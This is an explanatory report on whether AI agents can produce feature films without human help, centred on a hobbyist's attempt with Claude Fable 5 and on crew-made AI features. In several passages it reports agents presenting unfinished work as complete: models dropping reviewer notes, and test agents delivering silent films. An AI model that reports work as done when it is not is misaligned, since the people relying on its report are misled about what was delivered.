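# Whether AI agents can carry out multi-day creative productions, such as a feature film, without human help

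## What an unattended film production would have to do

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, calls another program to carry it out, reads the result and chooses again. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives a similar definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

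Software suits unattended work by AI agents. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, it is fairly easy to evaluate by checking whether the code runs and passes its tests. A feature film is harder because it takes many kinds of work in several media, the parts have to fit together over an hour and a half or more, and no program can establish that the result is worth watching. Whether an agent could turn a written description into a finished film over several days without human help depends on what the job involves.

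### The agent and its tools

A language model only turns input into output. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies its instructions and tools, often gives it somewhere to keep notes, and calls the model repeatedly in a loop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes the "scaffolding" (the instructions and tool descriptions) from the "harness" (the program that runs the loop). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms and says that testing an agent tests the model and scaffold together. A capable model may therefore produce a poor film because its scaffold is poor.

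A tool call is one request from the agent to another program, such as a request to generate a clip from an image or to lower the music under a line of dialogue. The model writes the tool's name and inputs, the scaffold runs the tool, and the tool returns a file, a report or an error message.

The results returned to the model must fit in its context window, the input it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists windows of one million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for the models current as of November 2026. These models take in text and images but return only text, so a Claude model cannot itself produce pictures, speech or video. It also cannot watch a clip or listen to a song directly. The scaffold must first turn the clip into still frames and the sound into a transcript, a set of measurements or another model's description.

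Video generators have the opposite limitation. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, the specification for the August 2026 version of one such model, lists video as the only output, in clips of 3 to 10 seconds. A clip is a continuous piece of generated video, usually 4 to 15 seconds long. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* presents the model as a step towards models that can make anything from any input, "starting with video". For now, the agent has to request pictures from an image generator, shots from a video generator, and dialogue and music from other models, then assemble the results with ordinary editing software.

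The agent can send only fairly narrow instructions. According to Google's developer guide for the same generator, a call contains a written prompt and, optionally, reference images of a person or object, or a first and last frame for the clip to connect. The model can also extend a scene using up to 10 seconds of footage from earlier calls, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, whereas its predecessors used only the final second. Ten seconds is still a tiny part of a feature, so if a character wears a green coat in scene 2 and again in scene 40, the agent has to keep track of the coat and include it in the instructions each time.

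### From the brief to the final cut

The agent starts from a brief, the initial description of the work, and writes a script with scenes, dialogue and any narration. It then turns the script into a storyboard, a shot-by-shot plan that gives the action, dialogue and duration of each shot. Timing first becomes a hard constraint at this stage, because the dialogue has to fit within each shot and the shot durations have to add up to the length of the film. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, an eight-second shot has room for 20 words.

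The agent then gives the storyboard to an image generator. A common method is to make reference pictures of each character and place, then use them to make keyframes, which are still images that set how each clip should look. Keyframes are used mainly to guard against character drift, an unintended change in a character's appearance from shot to shot. The video generator takes a keyframe and a description of the movement and returns a clip, often with its own sound. The agent keeps the clip, trims it or tries again.

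Sound depends on the earlier stages because dialogue has to match lips, effects have to match events, and music has to run smoothly across clips that each came with different background noise. Editing then arranges picture and sound into a cut, a complete edited version of the film. The agent reviews the cut against the brief and goes back to whichever stage caused each fault. A change there usually means redoing everything that depended on it.

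*StudioBench* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test in which language models make short films alone, describes production as a chain of dependencies. A keyframe is used to make a clip, the clip is trimmed, and the trimmed clip goes into the edit. The paper maps this chain for every run by linking two tool calls whenever one read a file the other had written. For films of one to three minutes, the median chain was nine steps deep.

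Suppose the script gives a sailor a scar on the right cheek, but the reference picture shows it on the left. The keyframes are made from the picture and the clips from the keyframes, so the scar is on the wrong cheek in all of them. No tool returns an error, because each one carried out its instructions. If the agent checks the reference picture against the script before making the keyframes, only one image has to be replaced. If it first notices the mistake in the finished cut, it has to replace every clip that shows the sailor's face, then trim the new clips, fit the dialogue to them and mix the sound again. Timing errors also carry over to later stages, so even skilled editing can't turn a 70-minute storyboard into a good 100-minute film.

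Checking at the end is a weak defence because it covers only what the agent chooses to examine. Xu and colleagues traced four films without sound, all made by the model MiMo v2.6 Pro, to a final mixing call that had set the volume to zero. The agent then checked its work by sampling frames or listing the file, but it never checked the soundtrack, so it delivered the films without sound.

### The size of the job

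A 100-minute film lasts 6,000 seconds, or 750 eight-second clips. The agent would have to generate 1,500 clips if it keeps half of them, or 3,000 if it keeps a quarter.

A film needs fewer clips if each one is longer. In July 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, doubled its generator's maximum clip length to 30 seconds (ByteDance, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026), and one such clip can hold several connected shots. Google's generator stopped at about 10 seconds at the time (Kobsik, *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio*, 2026). By November Google had reached 15 seconds, and a second Chinese developer, Sand.ai, had released a model with 30-second clips (Faisal, *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*, 2026). A 100-minute film needs at least 400 clips at 15 seconds each, or at least 200 at 30 seconds.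 Longer clips leave fewer joins to get right, though each rejected clip wastes more footage.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (gen-ai.news, 2026) lists a price of $0.07 per second at 720p, a modest high-definition resolution. At that price, 100 minutes of footage would cost $420, or $1,680 if the agent keeps one clip in four. That may be a noticeable expense for a hobbyist, but not for a film company.

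Keeping track of the material looks harder. At 24 frames a second, a 100-minute film has 144,000 frames. A model with a million-token window that took them all in at once would have about seven tokens for each, with no room left for the script. The agent therefore has to work from samples and its own notes, and it can miss a fault between two sampled frames. It also has to make more decisions. The median run in the tests by Xu and colleagues took 121 tool calls for a film of three minutes at most. At that rate, a 100-minute film would take more than 4,000.

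Small error rates also add up over so many clips. If each of 750 clips independently had a 1% chance of a serious fault, the film would contain seven or eight bad clips on average, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 1,900. An audience may forgive eight bad clips but is less likely to forgive a fault that runs through a whole character or subplot, which is the kind that the chain of dependencies tends to produce.

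### Degrees of human intervention

Human intervention means any human input after the brief that changes the work or decides what happens next. It comes in degrees:

- A brief only. A person describes the film, sets the limits in advance and next sees the finished work. Xu and colleagues ran their tests in this way, with 200 tool calls and four or eight hours per film.
- Permissions and budget. A person approves further spending, renews access to a service or tells the agent to carry on. This involves no artistic judgement, though the production might have stopped without it.
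- Notes on a draft. A person watches a cut and lists what is wrong, and the agent makes the repairs. The maker of a feature attempted with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 worked in this way.
- Choosing clips. A person looks through several versions of a shot and picks the one to use.
- Editing by hand. A person trims, reorders or replaces material directly, and the agent is closer to an assistant.

The order is only rough, because hundreds of detailed notes can shape a film more than choosing between two versions of a few shots. People can also use notes to point out that a scene has failed, which the agent may be unable to recognise at all. The number of interventions is not a reliable measure of human involvement either. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, warns that an AI which needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways,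 so that each intervention takes more human labour. A useful account of a production would give the hours people spent and the decisions they made.

A film whose pictures and sounds were all generated by AI was not necessarily made without human help, because people may still have made the decisions. ByteDance launched its video generator with a short film "produced end-to-end by Seedance 2.5". Seedance turns prompts and reference material into video, but a person or another program still has to decide what film to make, write the prompts and judge the results. A director could write every line, reject nineteen clips out of twenty, edit the rest by hand and still truthfully say that AI made every image. An AI-generated feature is therefore good evidence of what video generators can do, but it is evidence of what agents can do only to the extent that its makers disclose who did what.

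### Three measures of length

Claims about "long" projects can refer to how long the agent runs, how long a human would need to do the same work, or how long the finished piece lasts.

An agent's running time is easy to measure but easily misread as a measure of how much work it does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the earlier Claude Fable 5 as suited to "days-long" tasks that previous models could not sustain, which most naturally means that the agent runs for days. But an agent that waits for a slow video generator, or repeats a failed call all night, runs for longer without doing more, while an agent that orders a hundred clips at once finishes sooner than one that orders them one at a time.

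A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

A film's length is different from both the time an agent takes to make it and the length of the task. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the median run lasted between 47 and 125 minutes, depending on the model, for films of one to three minutes. A longer film is also not necessarily a longer task in METR's sense. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one. By the same reasoning, 750 unrelated clips are 750 small jobs. A feature becomes one long job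 because its parts depend on each other. The ending has to follow from the opening, for example, and a sailor with a scar has to keep it from shot to shot.

### Finishing and finishing well

An agent may finish by saying that it has completed a film. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A program can check that a film file exists, runs for 100 minutes and has a soundtrack that is not silent. These checks are useful, as the silent films show, but a film can pass all of them and still make no sense.

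Descript, a company whose agent helps people edit video, divides success in a similar way. According to Anthropic, Descript tests whether the agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked, and does it well. Current models vary most on the last of these. Xu and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and concluded that they reliably finish films but don't reliably make good ones. Those films ran for three minutes at most. A feature raises three separate questions: whether an agent can keep working for as long as the production takes, whether it then delivers a complete film, and whether the film is any good.

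## A feature film attempted with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026

In July 2026, Josh Snider, who runs a small YouTube channel of AI-made music videos, published an account of a feature film he made with AI agents doing most of the work. The film adapts *The House on the Borderland*, a 1908 horror novel by William Hope Hodgson about a recluse who fights off pig-like creatures and has visions of the distant future. Claude Fable 5 planned the film and instructed the other AI models that produced its pictures and sound. The final cut runs just under 1 hour 48 minutes.

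Snider wanted to know whether a language model could make a feature film on its own, and he concluded that it couldn't. He considers the film a failure even with his help. He thought it was good enough to put his name to by the standards of small YouTube channels, but not by those of films in general.

### From music videos to a feature

He had some reason to expect better. AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, and making a film didn't seem harder than that. He added that the length of the work alone shouldn't have been an obstacle, because METR's time-horizon benchmark was already saturated.

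His own earlier projects had also gone fairly smoothly. In *LLM Self-Expression Through Music Videos* (2026), Snider describes asking language models to invent a song, write the lyrics, storyboard the video and proofread the result. The process ended when he rendered the video. He had tried video games first but gave them up, because a game worked well only after he had played it and pointed out what was broken, and his feedback pulled the game away from the model's own idea. Errors did less damage in music videos, because an odd transition doesn't stop a video the way a missing trigger can stop a game, and viewers are used to music videos being strange.

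By the time of the follow-up, *LLM Self-Expression Through Music Videos, Part 2* (2026), he had made seven albums of videos this way. Claude Opus and the smaller Claude Sonnet did about equally well, and he suspected that beyond a certain level of skill, a stronger model made little difference to the task.

Like the games, the feature needed many rounds of correction, even though Fable 5 was newer and more capable than the models that had storyboarded the albums. One likely reason is that working from a song removes many of the hardest decisions. The song sets the running time and provides a continuous soundtrack, and the pictures don't have to tell a story. For the feature, the agent had to decide how long each event should last and make the audience understand why it happened.

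### Twelve models from five companies

Snider used twelve models, which divided the work as follows:

| Model | Company | Work on the film |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Writing code, coordinating the other models, reviewing their work |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | Independent opinions in reviews |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Routine work that had to meet a high standard |
| Whisper | OpenAI | Reviewing audio |
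| gpt-image-2 | OpenAI | Editing reference images |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | Reviewing video |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | Reference images and keyframes |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Google | High-quality standalone clips |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | Google | Chains of connected clips, at middling quality |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | Google | Cheap clips |
| edge-tts | Microsoft | Narration |
| Suno v5.5 | Suno | Soundtrack |

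Fable had to write a request for everything it wanted, send it to a model that had no other information about the film, and judge the result. Snider found that this took a lot of time. Fable would ask Suno for music or Veo for a shot, get mediocre work, and struggle to check how good it was. It also had trouble telling whether its instructions were at fault or the other model couldn't do what it had asked. An agent should rewrite an unclear prompt, but if the generator can't draw what the prompt describes, rewriting wastes money and the agent should change the shot.

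### Errors of timing

Snider told Fable to plan a feature-length film of a 50,945-word book that takes about five hours as an audiobook. Fable's first storyboard ran for 49 minutes. GPT 5.6 Sol reviewed it and found no problem with the length. Snider eventually got Fable to write a version lasting an hour and 45 minutes, which he thought covered the book without being consistently too fast or too slow.

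"Feature-length" is a loose term, and a target in minutes might have prevented the mistake. In reply to a comment, Snider also accepted that the storyboard's format could explain part of it. He had asked for a plan made of Veo clips, so its running time was the sum of the clip lengths, while a human production would probably have expanded large parts of the same plan during filming. Still, 49 minutes is about a sixth of the audiobook's length, and neither of two leading models flagged the length.

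The same problem recurred in individual shots. Snider repeatedly had to correct Fable for putting dialogue and several actions into eight seconds. It also scripted 30 seconds of narration for 40 seconds of footage, and he counted the 10 seconds with no voice as an error.

An ordinary program could have caught some of these errors. A few lines of code can add up the shot lengths in a storyboard and compare the total with a target, or compare the length of a narration file with that of its footage. Judging whether a man can plausibly cross a room, find a letter and react to it in eight seconds is harder to automate. Part of the timing problem may therefore have come from the scaffold, and a better one could have reduced it without any change to Fable.

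### Faults in the clips

On 22 July Gemini Omni Flash ranked first on Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard of text-to-video models. The version Snider used made clips of 4 to 12 seconds and could not extend them, so he used it only for short standalone shots. The rest of the film came from Veo 3.1, an older Google generator that could continue one clip into the next.

Veo kept making the same mistakes. Hodgson's "swine-things" usually came out as ordinary pigs. Veo swapped left and right, gave lines to the wrong character, dropped parts of an action, and added cuts and dissolves that nobody had asked for. Faces were a constant problem. Telling it to leave something out rarely worked.

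These faults made the timing errors worse. Fable had difficulty writing prompts that suited the length of a clip, and Veo did poorly with prompts that contained too much or too little action.

Snider found that a shot that failed the first time was much more likely to fail when generated again. The faults still visible in the film had all remained after more than two attempts. He reports that the returns from further attempts diminished sharply before the film was any good. A larger budget would have paid for more attempts, but many would have gone into shots that Veo couldn't do.

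### How much footage survived

Snider published exact totals for the footage. The prices below apply the rate for Gemini Omni Flash at the time, $0.10 a second.

| | Clips | Footage | Price at $0.10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 849 | 6,454 s (1 h 48 min) | $645 |
| Rejected | 5,509 | 45,007 s (12 h 30 min) | $4,501 |
| Total | 6,358 | 51,461 s (14 h 18 min) | $5,146 |

About 13% of the clips made it into the film, well below the 25% that would be a cautious guess when planning a feature. At that rate, a film that uses 750 clips would require making about 5,600.

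The 13% does not measure how often Veo or Omni Flash succeeds, because an agent or a person may discard a good clip when the storyboard or an adjacent shot changes. Shots also varied a lot around the average. Since failures tended to repeat, some shots presumably worked almost at once while others took far more than seven attempts.

The $5,146 figure is also only illustrative, because much of the footage came from the Veo models rather than Omni Flash. Snider paid for the language models through subscriptions at $200 a month, but he estimates that he used about $5,000 worth of tokens. At list prices, the whole production might therefore have cost around $10,000. He calls that sort of sum a bargain compared with a Hollywood production, but he was paying for a hobby, and he used cheaper video generators for much of the film to save money.

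### Reviewing what the agent could not see or hear

Fable couldn't watch the film it was making, so Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed the video and Whisper reviewed the audio. Whisper is a speech-recognition model, so its transcripts can show whether the narrator spoke the right words, but very little about whether the music is too loud or the voice suits the scene. Snider lists poor vision, hearing and integration between media among the main obstacles to the project.

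Viewers found many errors that remained after all the reviewing. In one scene, a man drinks from a bottle and drops it on the floor, then eats the glass, which has turned into a cookie. In another, two characters admire a waterfall while looking in the opposite direction. When they decide to get closer, they take a few steps towards the camera before turning round. Any single frame of these scenes could look fine, so to notice the mistakes, a reviewer has to compare what a character says or does with what appears on screen a few seconds earlier or later.

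### Four hundred lines of notes

After watching a cut, Snider typically wrote around 400 lines of comments on what was wrong and asked the models to fix it. That is one line for every 16 seconds of film, or roughly one for every two clips.

He thought none of the repairs should have been too difficult. The models usually dealt with the large classes of problem first, then treated the work as finished and didn't go back through the list for what remained. On his third or fifth viewing, he was still finding errors he had reported earlier and expected to be gone.

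Snider attributed this to context rot, in which models lose details in a long context, an effect researchers have also studied in experiments. He did not think the models were knowingly passing off incomplete work as complete. His explanation is plausible, but the outcome would look much the same if the models had retained the list and stopped early because the biggest problems were gone. A log of when the agent last opened the notes would help distinguish between the two explanations, but he did not publish one.

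### What the human did

Snider chose the book and the medium, which belongs to the brief and doesn't count as intervention. After that he took part in every stage:

- Storyboard. He rejected the 49-minute version and pressed for one more than twice as long.
- Shot planning. He repeatedly corrected shots that held too much action, and narration that didn't match its footage.
- Generation. He gave Fable permission to carry out long runs of video generation, and he paid for them.
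- Review. He watched successive cuts and wrote about 400 lines of notes on each.
- Repairs. He checked the new cuts against his earlier notes and reported again the errors that the models had missed.
- Release. He decided when further work was no longer worthwhile and published the film.

This list probably understates his share, because he gave no count of his hours or messages. Watching a full-length cut five times would take nine hours, not including the time to write notes. But he seems to have left most of the hands-on work to the agents, including the code, the prompts, the calls to the generators and the changes to the storyboard. He acted as a demanding producer, and the film depended on his notes at every stage.

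### Whether agency was the obstacle

Snider wrote that he "would not say agency is an obstacle for this work". He reported that Fable could determine what to do. With his permission and without oversight, it supervised hours of video generation, fixed bugs in its own software and its connections to other services, and devised and made storyboard edits.

That is good evidence that Fable could keep a production moving, but weaker evidence that it could do so alone for several days, because the unattended stretches he describes lasted hours and he gave it new instructions between them.

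His account of the notes also counts against the claim. Anyone working alone has to know when the work is finished, and he says the models repeatedly got this wrong. Forgetting may well have been the cause, but a person with a bad memory and 400 jobs can work down a written list and tick off each one. Most people would consider choosing to do so part of agency. The models had the list and didn't return to it. The silent films in the tests by Xu and colleagues are a similar case.

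The disagreement is partly about what "agency" means. Snider is probably right that Fable had enough of it to take the next sensible step without a prompt. But if agency includes checking one's own work against the request before stopping, the lack of it was one of the main obstacles. This second sense matters more for an unattended production. Without Snider, the agent would presumably have gone ahead with a 49-minute storyboard, and nobody would have written the notes.

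The failure may still be easy to fix. A scaffold could store each note as a separate task and keep the run from ending until the agent had recorded a repair and a check for every one. Snider doesn't report trying this. Such a scaffold would help little with errors that no human had listed, such as the glass that turns into a cookie, because the agent would first have to notice them.

### How viewers judged the film

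Commenters mostly found the film funny, but not in a way Hodgson intended. One wrote that the scenes were usually physically plausible, but that events often made no sense and there was almost no continuity between cuts. The same viewer thought the audio "pretty decent", except when it fell silent or narration overlapped, and attributed much of that to a reliance on narration that most good films would avoid.

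Snider agreed there was a lot of narration. Some of it explained things the video had failed to show. Some came naturally from the book, which is written as the diary of a man who has almost no dialogue and spends half his time wandering alone or having cosmic visions. This made the book a fairly lenient test, because a story told largely through conversation would have needed many more shots of the right character speaking the right line, which Veo often got wrong.

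The book's strangeness could also have helped by disguising the errors. One viewer said it became hard to tell which oddities belonged to the story and which came from the AI. During a round or two of editing, Snider hoped that the remaining faults would pass as part of the haunting, but he concluded that they didn't.

Another commenter pointed to a small channel where one man makes 20-minute animated episodes with AI, and called them significantly better. The man generates the video with ByteDance's Seedance 2 model and assembles it himself in the editing program DaVinci. The commenter took the difference as a sign that somewhat more human supervision gives significantly better results.

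Snider was less sure, because Seedance is also a better and more expensive generator than the ones he had used. The episodes are also less than a fifth as long as his film, and they adapt a manga, so someone had already drawn the characters and broken the story into pictures. The comparison fits the view that human taste still adds a lot, but it can't show how much.

### How much one case can establish

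Snider is a fairly credible witness. He published the film, so anyone can check its length and faults, and he called it a failure when he could have presented it as a breakthrough. He also gave more exact totals for clips and seconds than most film-makers do. But his description is the only evidence of what happened between the brief and the final cut.

The case shows that in July 2026 one hobbyist working with agents could complete a feature-length film. The models failed to make a good film even with help, which is strong evidence that this combination of models would not have made one unattended.

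The project is much weaker evidence about Claude Fable 5 by itself. Snider made the film once, with one scaffold, and didn't repeat it with a different coordinating model or with the best generator for every shot. When a scene makes no sense, the cause may be Fable's prompt, Veo, the reviewing models or the budget. He also didn't run a second copy of the project to the end without his notes, which would have directly tested what they contributed.

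The case also can't show how much of the trouble came from the film's length. A commenter asked Snider why he hadn't begun with a short film. He replied that he had already used the same pipeline on several, and that they had the same problems but weren't impressive enough to write about. Much of the failure would therefore probably have occurred in a five-minute film too. The unfinished notes are the clearest exception, because a five-minute film with the same density of notes would have had about 20 lines of them instead of 400.

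### Forecasts and later attempts

Snider expects all of these problems to be fixed by the end of 2027. He argues that Claude also gives wildly wrong estimates of how long software projects will take, and that developers will work hard to fix a weakness that affects so many uses once it holds up something important. His other reasons are the general trend and the way earlier problems have gone away. He doesn't know whether the solution will be a single model that writes, films and edits, or specialised models that coordinate better.

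When a viewer asked how soon AI films would stop being obviously silly, he said he expected it within two years. He added that progress had been slower than he expected in January because the leading laboratories were no longer competing to have the best video generator. Both forecasts are informed guesses by one person who has used the tools, based mostly on extrapolation. At least one limit is already gone, because a later version of Omni Flash can extend its clips.

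Snider planned to adapt every classic science-fiction novel in the public domain and thought he could finish by the end of 2026. *Flatland* was a candidate for the next film because a program for mathematical animation could draw its world of geometric shapes without Veo. He mentioned no second adaptation in his posts up to mid-November 2026, which were about interpretability, the risks of AI and the Doomsday argument. He may have released films on his channel without writing about them.

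Newer agents have needed less help, but on far shorter works. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *马斯克激情转发！Opus 5.5代码直出音乐MV火了* (2026) that in September 2026 a user called donald spoke to Claude Opus 5.5 for five minutes, left it alone for 12 hours, and came back to a finished music video lasting 2 minutes 21 seconds. He had supplied the song and an existing video for reference, so the music again determined the length. At the same pace, a film as long as *The House on the Borderland* would take about 23 days, though an agent could shorten that by working on several scenes at once.

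DoNews' *Opus5.5真能拍电影，Seedance危险了* (October 2026) describes what may be the same run, under the username anabology, and praises the consistency of its characters and style. Opus 5.5 requested still pictures from the image generator Midjourney and wrote code to animate them instead of using a video generator, which avoided many of the faults that Veo had introduced. It inspected still frames and corrected the code when a face changed or a subtitle covered the subject. The reporter then tried the method on a scene from a *Yu-Gi-Oh!* series. In the resulting 90-second clip, the hero looked right, but a second character differed noticeably from the original and the dragon at the centre of the scene was almost entirely wrong.

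Ordinary users had mixed results as well. In *30 Creators Tested What Claude Opus 5.5 Can Do*, Karo, MacLellan and colleagues (2026) asked newsletter writers to give Opus 5.5 the same vague prompt for a video about their publication. The 21 who scored their own results gave a median of 6 out of 10, and six gave 3 or less. One participant revised her video and raised her score from 5 to 7.5. Karo concluded that a single vague prompt often produces a decent first draft but rarely a finished video.

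No comparable attempt to leave a feature largely to an agent seems to have become public by early December 2026. Hooroo Jackson, whose AI-generated feature *Strings* came out in February, estimates that 15 to 20% of its cuts are "agentic", presumably meaning that an agent made them. Ash Koosha wrote, directed and scored the two-and-a-half-hour *Odysseus: The Fall* almost alone, according to gen-ai.news' *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie is 2.5 hours too long* (2026), but he did not hand the film to an agent. Zack London directed *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which consists entirely of AI-generated images and opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). About 31 people made it, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026).

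## AI-generated features made by human crews

Most makers of AI-generated features decide for themselves what to ask the generators for, which clips to keep and how to put them together. Snider tried to hand these decisions to Claude Fable 5.

### Who made the decisions

*Hell Grind*, a 95-minute fantasy about four street kids who awaken a dark force, is the best documented of these films. Higgsfield, a San Francisco company whose platform offers video generators from several developers, made the film. It showed the film in Cannes in May 2026, but at a side event rather than the festival, according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*. ByteDance hosted the screening, and its Seedance 2.0 was the main generator, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 hits Cannes with 95-minute AI film Hell Grind* (2026). Both companies were advertising their products,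 and nearly all the production figures come from Higgsfield.

Fifteen people in Kazakhstan made the film. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* describes them as professional directors, cinematographers and editors. Several shared the directing, including Aitore Zholdaskali, who had already made films the traditional way. Barlow writes in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks* that the human contribution was the story, the editing and the choice of scenes.

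In *The sheer hell of Hell Grind*, Bleasdale names Adilkhan Yerzhanov as one of the film's two writers but could not establish whether AI had helped them write the script. Higgsfield's head of communications told Screen Daily that the script was essentially human work.

The prompts raise a similar doubt. They often ran to about 3,000 words for 15 seconds of video, and covered the lens, the lighting and even the laws of gravity. A 95-minute film contains 380 stretches of 15 seconds, so prompts of that length would total 1.14 million words. Each of the 15 people would have had to write about 5,400 words a day for two weeks, before any rewriting. They probably reused a lot of text, had a language model draft the prompts, or both.

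Higgsfield's next feature, *The Cully Hill Boys*, came out in August 2026. It is a 110-minute comedy about East London rappers who steal a boat full of cash, and it uses licensed celebrity likenesses. The company hired a human screenwriter, according to Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026). Production took four weeks and cost $2 million, half of it for AI tokens.

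A core team of five used Seedance 2.0 to make the 120-minute *Flames of Dachen*, about young volunteers who resettled a Chinese island in 1956. China Daily's *Five-person crew completes AI feature in 48 days* (2026) reports that the film cost under 500,000 yuan, or about $69,000. The chief producer, Wang Zhengduo, said the main difficulties were recreating the historical settings, keeping the film visually consistent, and managing compliance and risk.

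Ash Koosha made *Odysseus: The Fall* almost alone and gave the hero his own face, gen-ai.news reports. He and Pooya Koosha had earlier produced and directed *Dreams of Violets*, a drama about the killing of Iranian protesters. Production took two months and cost less than $2,000, according to *"Dreams of Violets" to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026), a press release from Ash Koosha's company, Fountain 0. The film runs for 75 minutes and draws on journalists' reports, eyewitness accounts and thousands of photographs, according to *In a First, a $2,000 AI Film Grabs Spotlight*.

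### The December cinema release

Only the pictures in *Gods Don't Give Gifts* are fully AI-generated, although CBS News calls it a "fully AI" feature. Actors recorded the voices, and people composed the music. The producer, Edward Saatchi, has been telling wary cinema owners that the film is "human-made", according to Inquisitr.

Zack London directed the film and wrote it with Jacob Batchelor. *Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how the crew made a shot. They prepared visual references, worked out the characters' movements and recorded the voices before writing any prompts. They might throw out a version because of a mistimed gesture or a glance in the wrong direction. If the footage still didn't match the recorded voice, the editor, Razvan Ilinca, recut the picture or the sound.

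This is close to the way animators work, with a generator in place of the people who draw or pose the characters. The Motion Picture Academy nevertheless ruled the film ineligible for the Oscar for animated features, because its rules require people to create the movement. The ruling does not contradict London's account of a large human production.

### Human days per finished minute

Dividing the crew's working days by the film's length gives a rough measure of the human labour an unattended agent would have to replace.

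| Film | Length | Crew and time | Person-days per finished minute | Reported cost | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hell Grind* | 95 min | 15 people, 14 days | 2.2 | Under $500,000 | Higgsfield, which sells the tools |
| *Flames of Dachen* | 120 min | 5 people, 48 days | 2.0 | Under $69,000 | China Daily, probably from the producers |
| *Dreams of Violets* | 75 min | 2 people, about 60 days | 1.6 | Under $2,000 | Fountain 0, which made the film |
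| *The Cully Hill Boys* | 110 min | Unknown number, four weeks | Unknown | $2 million | Probably Higgsfield |
| *Odysseus: The Fall* | 150 min | Mostly one person, unknown time | Unknown | Unknown | gen-ai.news |

The three known figures are similar, even though one film reportedly cost 250 times as much as another. If *The Cully Hill Boys* had a full-time crew of 15, its figure would be 3.8.

All three figures are probably too low. *Hell Grind*'s 210 person-days cover only the "generation window" described in Higgsfield's press release, as quoted in woman.ph's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*. Bleasdale couldn't tell whether the writing fell within the two weeks. Higgsfield first planned the film as a series, and if the crew finished the 25-minute opening episode before the two weeks began, the count leaves out the work on a quarter of the film. The figure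 for *Flames of Dachen* covers only a "core team" during "main production". Workdays on a two-week rush job may also be much longer than eight hours.

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* took far more work. London says his team of about 31 put in 60-hour weeks for a year. If everyone did so all year, that would be about 12,000 eight-hour days. They presumably didn't, but even a tenth of that would be nearly six times the total for *Hell Grind*. Either the smaller productions left a lot out of their figures, or making an AI-generated film with more care still takes a great deal of human time.

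The cost claims for *Hell Grind* also call for caution. Computing took $400,000 of the budget, which leaves at most $100,000 to pay 15 people and cover everything else. No Film School suspects that the budget reflects what the clips cost, or would cost, on Higgsfield's own platform, so part of it may be list prices rather than money spent. Higgsfield's estimate that a comparable traditional film would cost $50 million is a marketing comparison that assumes the two films would be equally good.

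### How much footage the crews discarded

For the first 25 minutes of *Hell Grind*, the crew generated 16,181 clips and ended up with 253 shots, or 64 clips for every finished shot. KOCPC's *Behind the Scenes of Hell Grind, the First AI Feature Film* (2026) reports that the crew discarded over 98% of the clips, whereas Snider's agent-led attempt discarded 87%.

Higgsfield had far more money for retries than Snider, and it had professionals who could see what was wrong with a clip, so its higher rejection rate does not show that Seedance was worse than the generators Snider used. A low rejection rate can mean that the clips are good, that nobody can afford another attempt, or that the reviewer doesn't notice the faults.

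A director's method also affects how many clips are discarded. Kévin Mendiboure, who made the short science-fiction horror film *Catacombs* alone in 2026, describes his method in Creative Bloq's *How a filmmaker turned a 10-year-old unmakeable movie idea into reality*. He first tested each prompt in Seedance's cheap, low-resolution mode. Once a prompt worked, he switched to high quality and generated several takes to choose from. Someone who works this way deliberately discards most clips, however good the generator is.

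Mendiboure made 3,229 images and clips in 242 hours spread over a month. That is about 30 eight-hour days, or three days per finished minute if the film lasts ten minutes. A ten-second helicopter sequence took him roughly ten hours. Another solo film-maker, van gogh pretzel 1998, reports needing almost 1,000 images and videos and about 120 hours to remake Denis Villeneuve's short film *Next Floor*.

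*Dreams of Violets* must have discarded a much smaller share of its footage than *Hell Grind*, unless its makers paid very little for video. At $0.10 a second, $2,000 buys about five and a half hours of footage, or four and a half times the length of the film. The $2,000 probably doesn't include any wages.

### What reviewers thought

Barlow saw the whole of *Hell Grind* at a London screening in June, as Higgsfield's guest. He found the characters consistent and the story mostly coherent, and he enjoyed the fights. But nothing in it looked real to him, and the scenes that should have felt human felt synthetic. Some of the dialogue, such as a character saying "Cool!" when about to die, sounded to him like a chatbot's attempt at a film script.

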